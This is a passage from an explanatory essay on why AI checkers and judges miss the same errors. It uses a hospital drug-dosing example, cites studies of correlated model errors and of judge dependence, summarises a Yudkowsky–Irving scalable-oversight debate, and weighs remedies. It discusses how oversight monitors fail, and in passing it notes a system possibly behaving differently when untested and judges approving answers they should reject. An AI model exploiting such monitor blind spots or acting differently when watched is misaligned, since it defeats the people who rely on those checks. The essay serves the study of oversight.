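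Ordinary testing can't easily establish that a dangerous error is very rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 accepted answers is dangerously wrong, a hospital would need about 30,000 accepted test answers without any such error, and it would have to know the right answer in every case. The result would apply only to patients who resemble those in the test, and only if the system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

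### What a second check adds

A second check could catch some of the 100 errors that the first one missed. If it also catches 80% of wrong answers, and its misses are independent of the first check's, 20 errors remain, but about 450 more right answers are rejected. If it misses exactly the same errors as the first check, all 100 remain. The hospital therefore needs to know how many of the first check's misses the second one catches, which it cannot work out from the second check's overall catch rate of 80%.

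Two checks can miss the same errors because some errors are hard to see. Suppose 400 of 500 wrong answers are easy to spot, and each check catches 95% of them, while the other 100 are subtle, and each check catches 20%. Each check then catches 80% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, one easy error and 64 subtle ones get past both checks. That total of 65 is more than three times the 20 expected if misses were independent across all 500 errors, and a third check of the same kind would still leave 51.

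Shared training makes the overlap worse. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests several reasons why models from different companies make similar errors: they learn from much of the same internet text, receive similar human feedback, and have similar designs. If many websites repeat the same false claim about a drug, one model may state it and another may accept it because both learned it from those sites.

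Several measurements show that models err together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Across more than 350 models, *Pramana* (2026) reports, the pairs gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models that picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. One model from Google and another from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so if a hospital replaces both its systems with better ones, the second may catch fewer of the first's errors.

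*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how much a panel loses in this way. Nine AI judges classified 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. They often made the same mistake, seeing contradictions that were not there. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes. For k judges with average correlation φ, it is

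k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

Adding more judges to the panel would never raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, unless the new judges were less correlated with the rest. In the hospital example, if the two checks' misses had a correlation of 0.39, about 51 errors would pass both. The misses of drug-dose checks might be more or less correlated than the errors of judges of text were.

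Some correlations exaggerate how much models share flaws. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But forecasters who all sensibly gave an event a 50% chance would all err in the same direction whatever happened, so part of that correlation comes from the events rather than from shared flaws. Ali (2026, *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*) looked for groups of questions that models got right or wrong together, as they would if the questions depended on the same missing knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern across 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters, and that came mainly from one small model. Shared errors on a multiple-choice test therefore do not always come from shared gaps in knowledge.

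*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about checking. It studied 18 models from six families and found that the more a judge's behaviour depended on that of the model it was judging, the more it tended to approve answers it should have rejected. The dependence appeared both within and between families.

Asking the same checker again may help even less. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined a training method in which a model writes a group of answers to each question and a verifier scores them all. The verifier tended to be right or wrong about a whole group at once. Hard questions may explain some of this. The result matters for the debate safety case, whose final test repeats the same kind of debate about the same paper. If each debate had an independent 20% chance of missing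 a falsehood, five debates would all miss it about 0.03% of the time. If the debates always failed on the same papers, all five would miss it 20% of the time.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on scalable oversight

Researchers disagree about how far better methods could fix this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades, debated Irving at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026 (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). They began by stating beliefs they thought the other might reject. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

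Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, and it could be true even if a sound method exists, because a company might not use the method, or might rush and use it badly. Irving gave this worry some support in a separate interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that the alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, and that companies racing one another would struggle to adopt the ones that work. He thinks even a little coordination by governments could make the difference, and that the time to slow down has already come.

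Irving's hopes depend on research that AI companies mostly neglect. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation working on aligning superintelligence. He wants to prove, in a simplified setting, that one training method fails on a known obstacle, such as obfuscated arguments, and another succeeds. Companies could then try the better method at scale. He expects AI to speed up this work because computers can check proofs.

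He also told 80,000 Hours that a model may not need to be perfect when it starts helping to supervise its own training. If it behaves well enough at the start, it may help make its successors behave better. But if it doesn't, behaviour could get worse with each round, and he doesn't know which will happen.

Irving's optimism is about future methods. He said in the same interview that nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified setting, that scalable oversight would work for a superintelligent model. Today's models also lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial exchange, whereas people can debate for hours. Experiments with short debates therefore reveal little about the long ones the theory describes. Even if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, a hospital might still be able to supervise a much weaker dosing tool. It would need evidence about that tool, which neither man's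 view of superalignment can provide.

### How much the remedies help

One remedy is to send doubtful cases to people. Suppose the hospital refers the least confident tenth of the 9,125 accepted answers to specialists, who catch 80% of the errors they see. If the referred answers contain 60 of the 100 errors, the specialists catch 48 and 52 remain. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the referred answers contain only about ten errors, so the specialists catch about eight and 92 remain.

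Confidence usually helps show which answers are likely to be wrong, but perhaps not well enough. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, people were wrong in a quarter of the answers they gave with a confidence of at least 85. Disagreement between AI models could also trigger referral, but this fails when the models make the same mistake, as they did in nearly every case where the judging model Jev was confidently wrong. The hospital could also refer some confident answers at random, which would at least let it estimate how many errors it is missing.

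Making decisions reversible reduces the harm from errors that nobody catches in advance. In the formula for total loss, it lowers ρ, the damage one decision can do. A doctor can start noradrenaline at a low rate, watch the patient's blood pressure for a few minutes and adjust the pump, so a poor recommendation need not lead to a large overdose. Several litres of fluid are much harder to remove once given. A wrongful conviction is only partly reversible, because a court can overturn it but can't restore the years spent in prison.

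Reversal also depends on somebody noticing the error in time. The Georgia divorce order was reversible, but it would have stood if the wife had not appealed. Caution can do harm too. No option is fully reversible for a patient in shock, who can die while the hospital waits for a second opinion, and some of the 475 right answers that the check rejected may have been for similarly urgent cases.

Checkers of different origin are less likely to miss the same errors. The easiest way to try this is to use models from two companies, but the pair that agreed on 99.87% of their shared errors also came from different companies. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* partly corrects for this problem by giving less weight to judges whose behaviour depends on that of other judges or the model under review. On a test of academic knowledge, a panel of three judges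 did better with these weights than with a majority vote or weighting by accuracy alone. Calculating the weights requires questions with known answers.

A check that uses different evidence should help more than another language model reading the same text. A program can compare the dose with the hospital's maximum, a doctor can examine the patient, and a nurse can weigh her again. The program would catch a tenfold overdose however persuasive the argument for it was, but it would miss a dose that was within the limit but wrong for this patient. The nurse might discover that the recorded weight belonged to someone else, which debate over the chart would not reveal.

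The hospital can measure how much such a check adds by planting errors and counting how many get past both checks. With 500 planted errors and a first check that catches 80%, only about 100 would be left to test the second. If the second check caught 60 of those, the hospital could estimate that it catches roughly 50% to 70% of the errors the first one misses. That estimate would cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.
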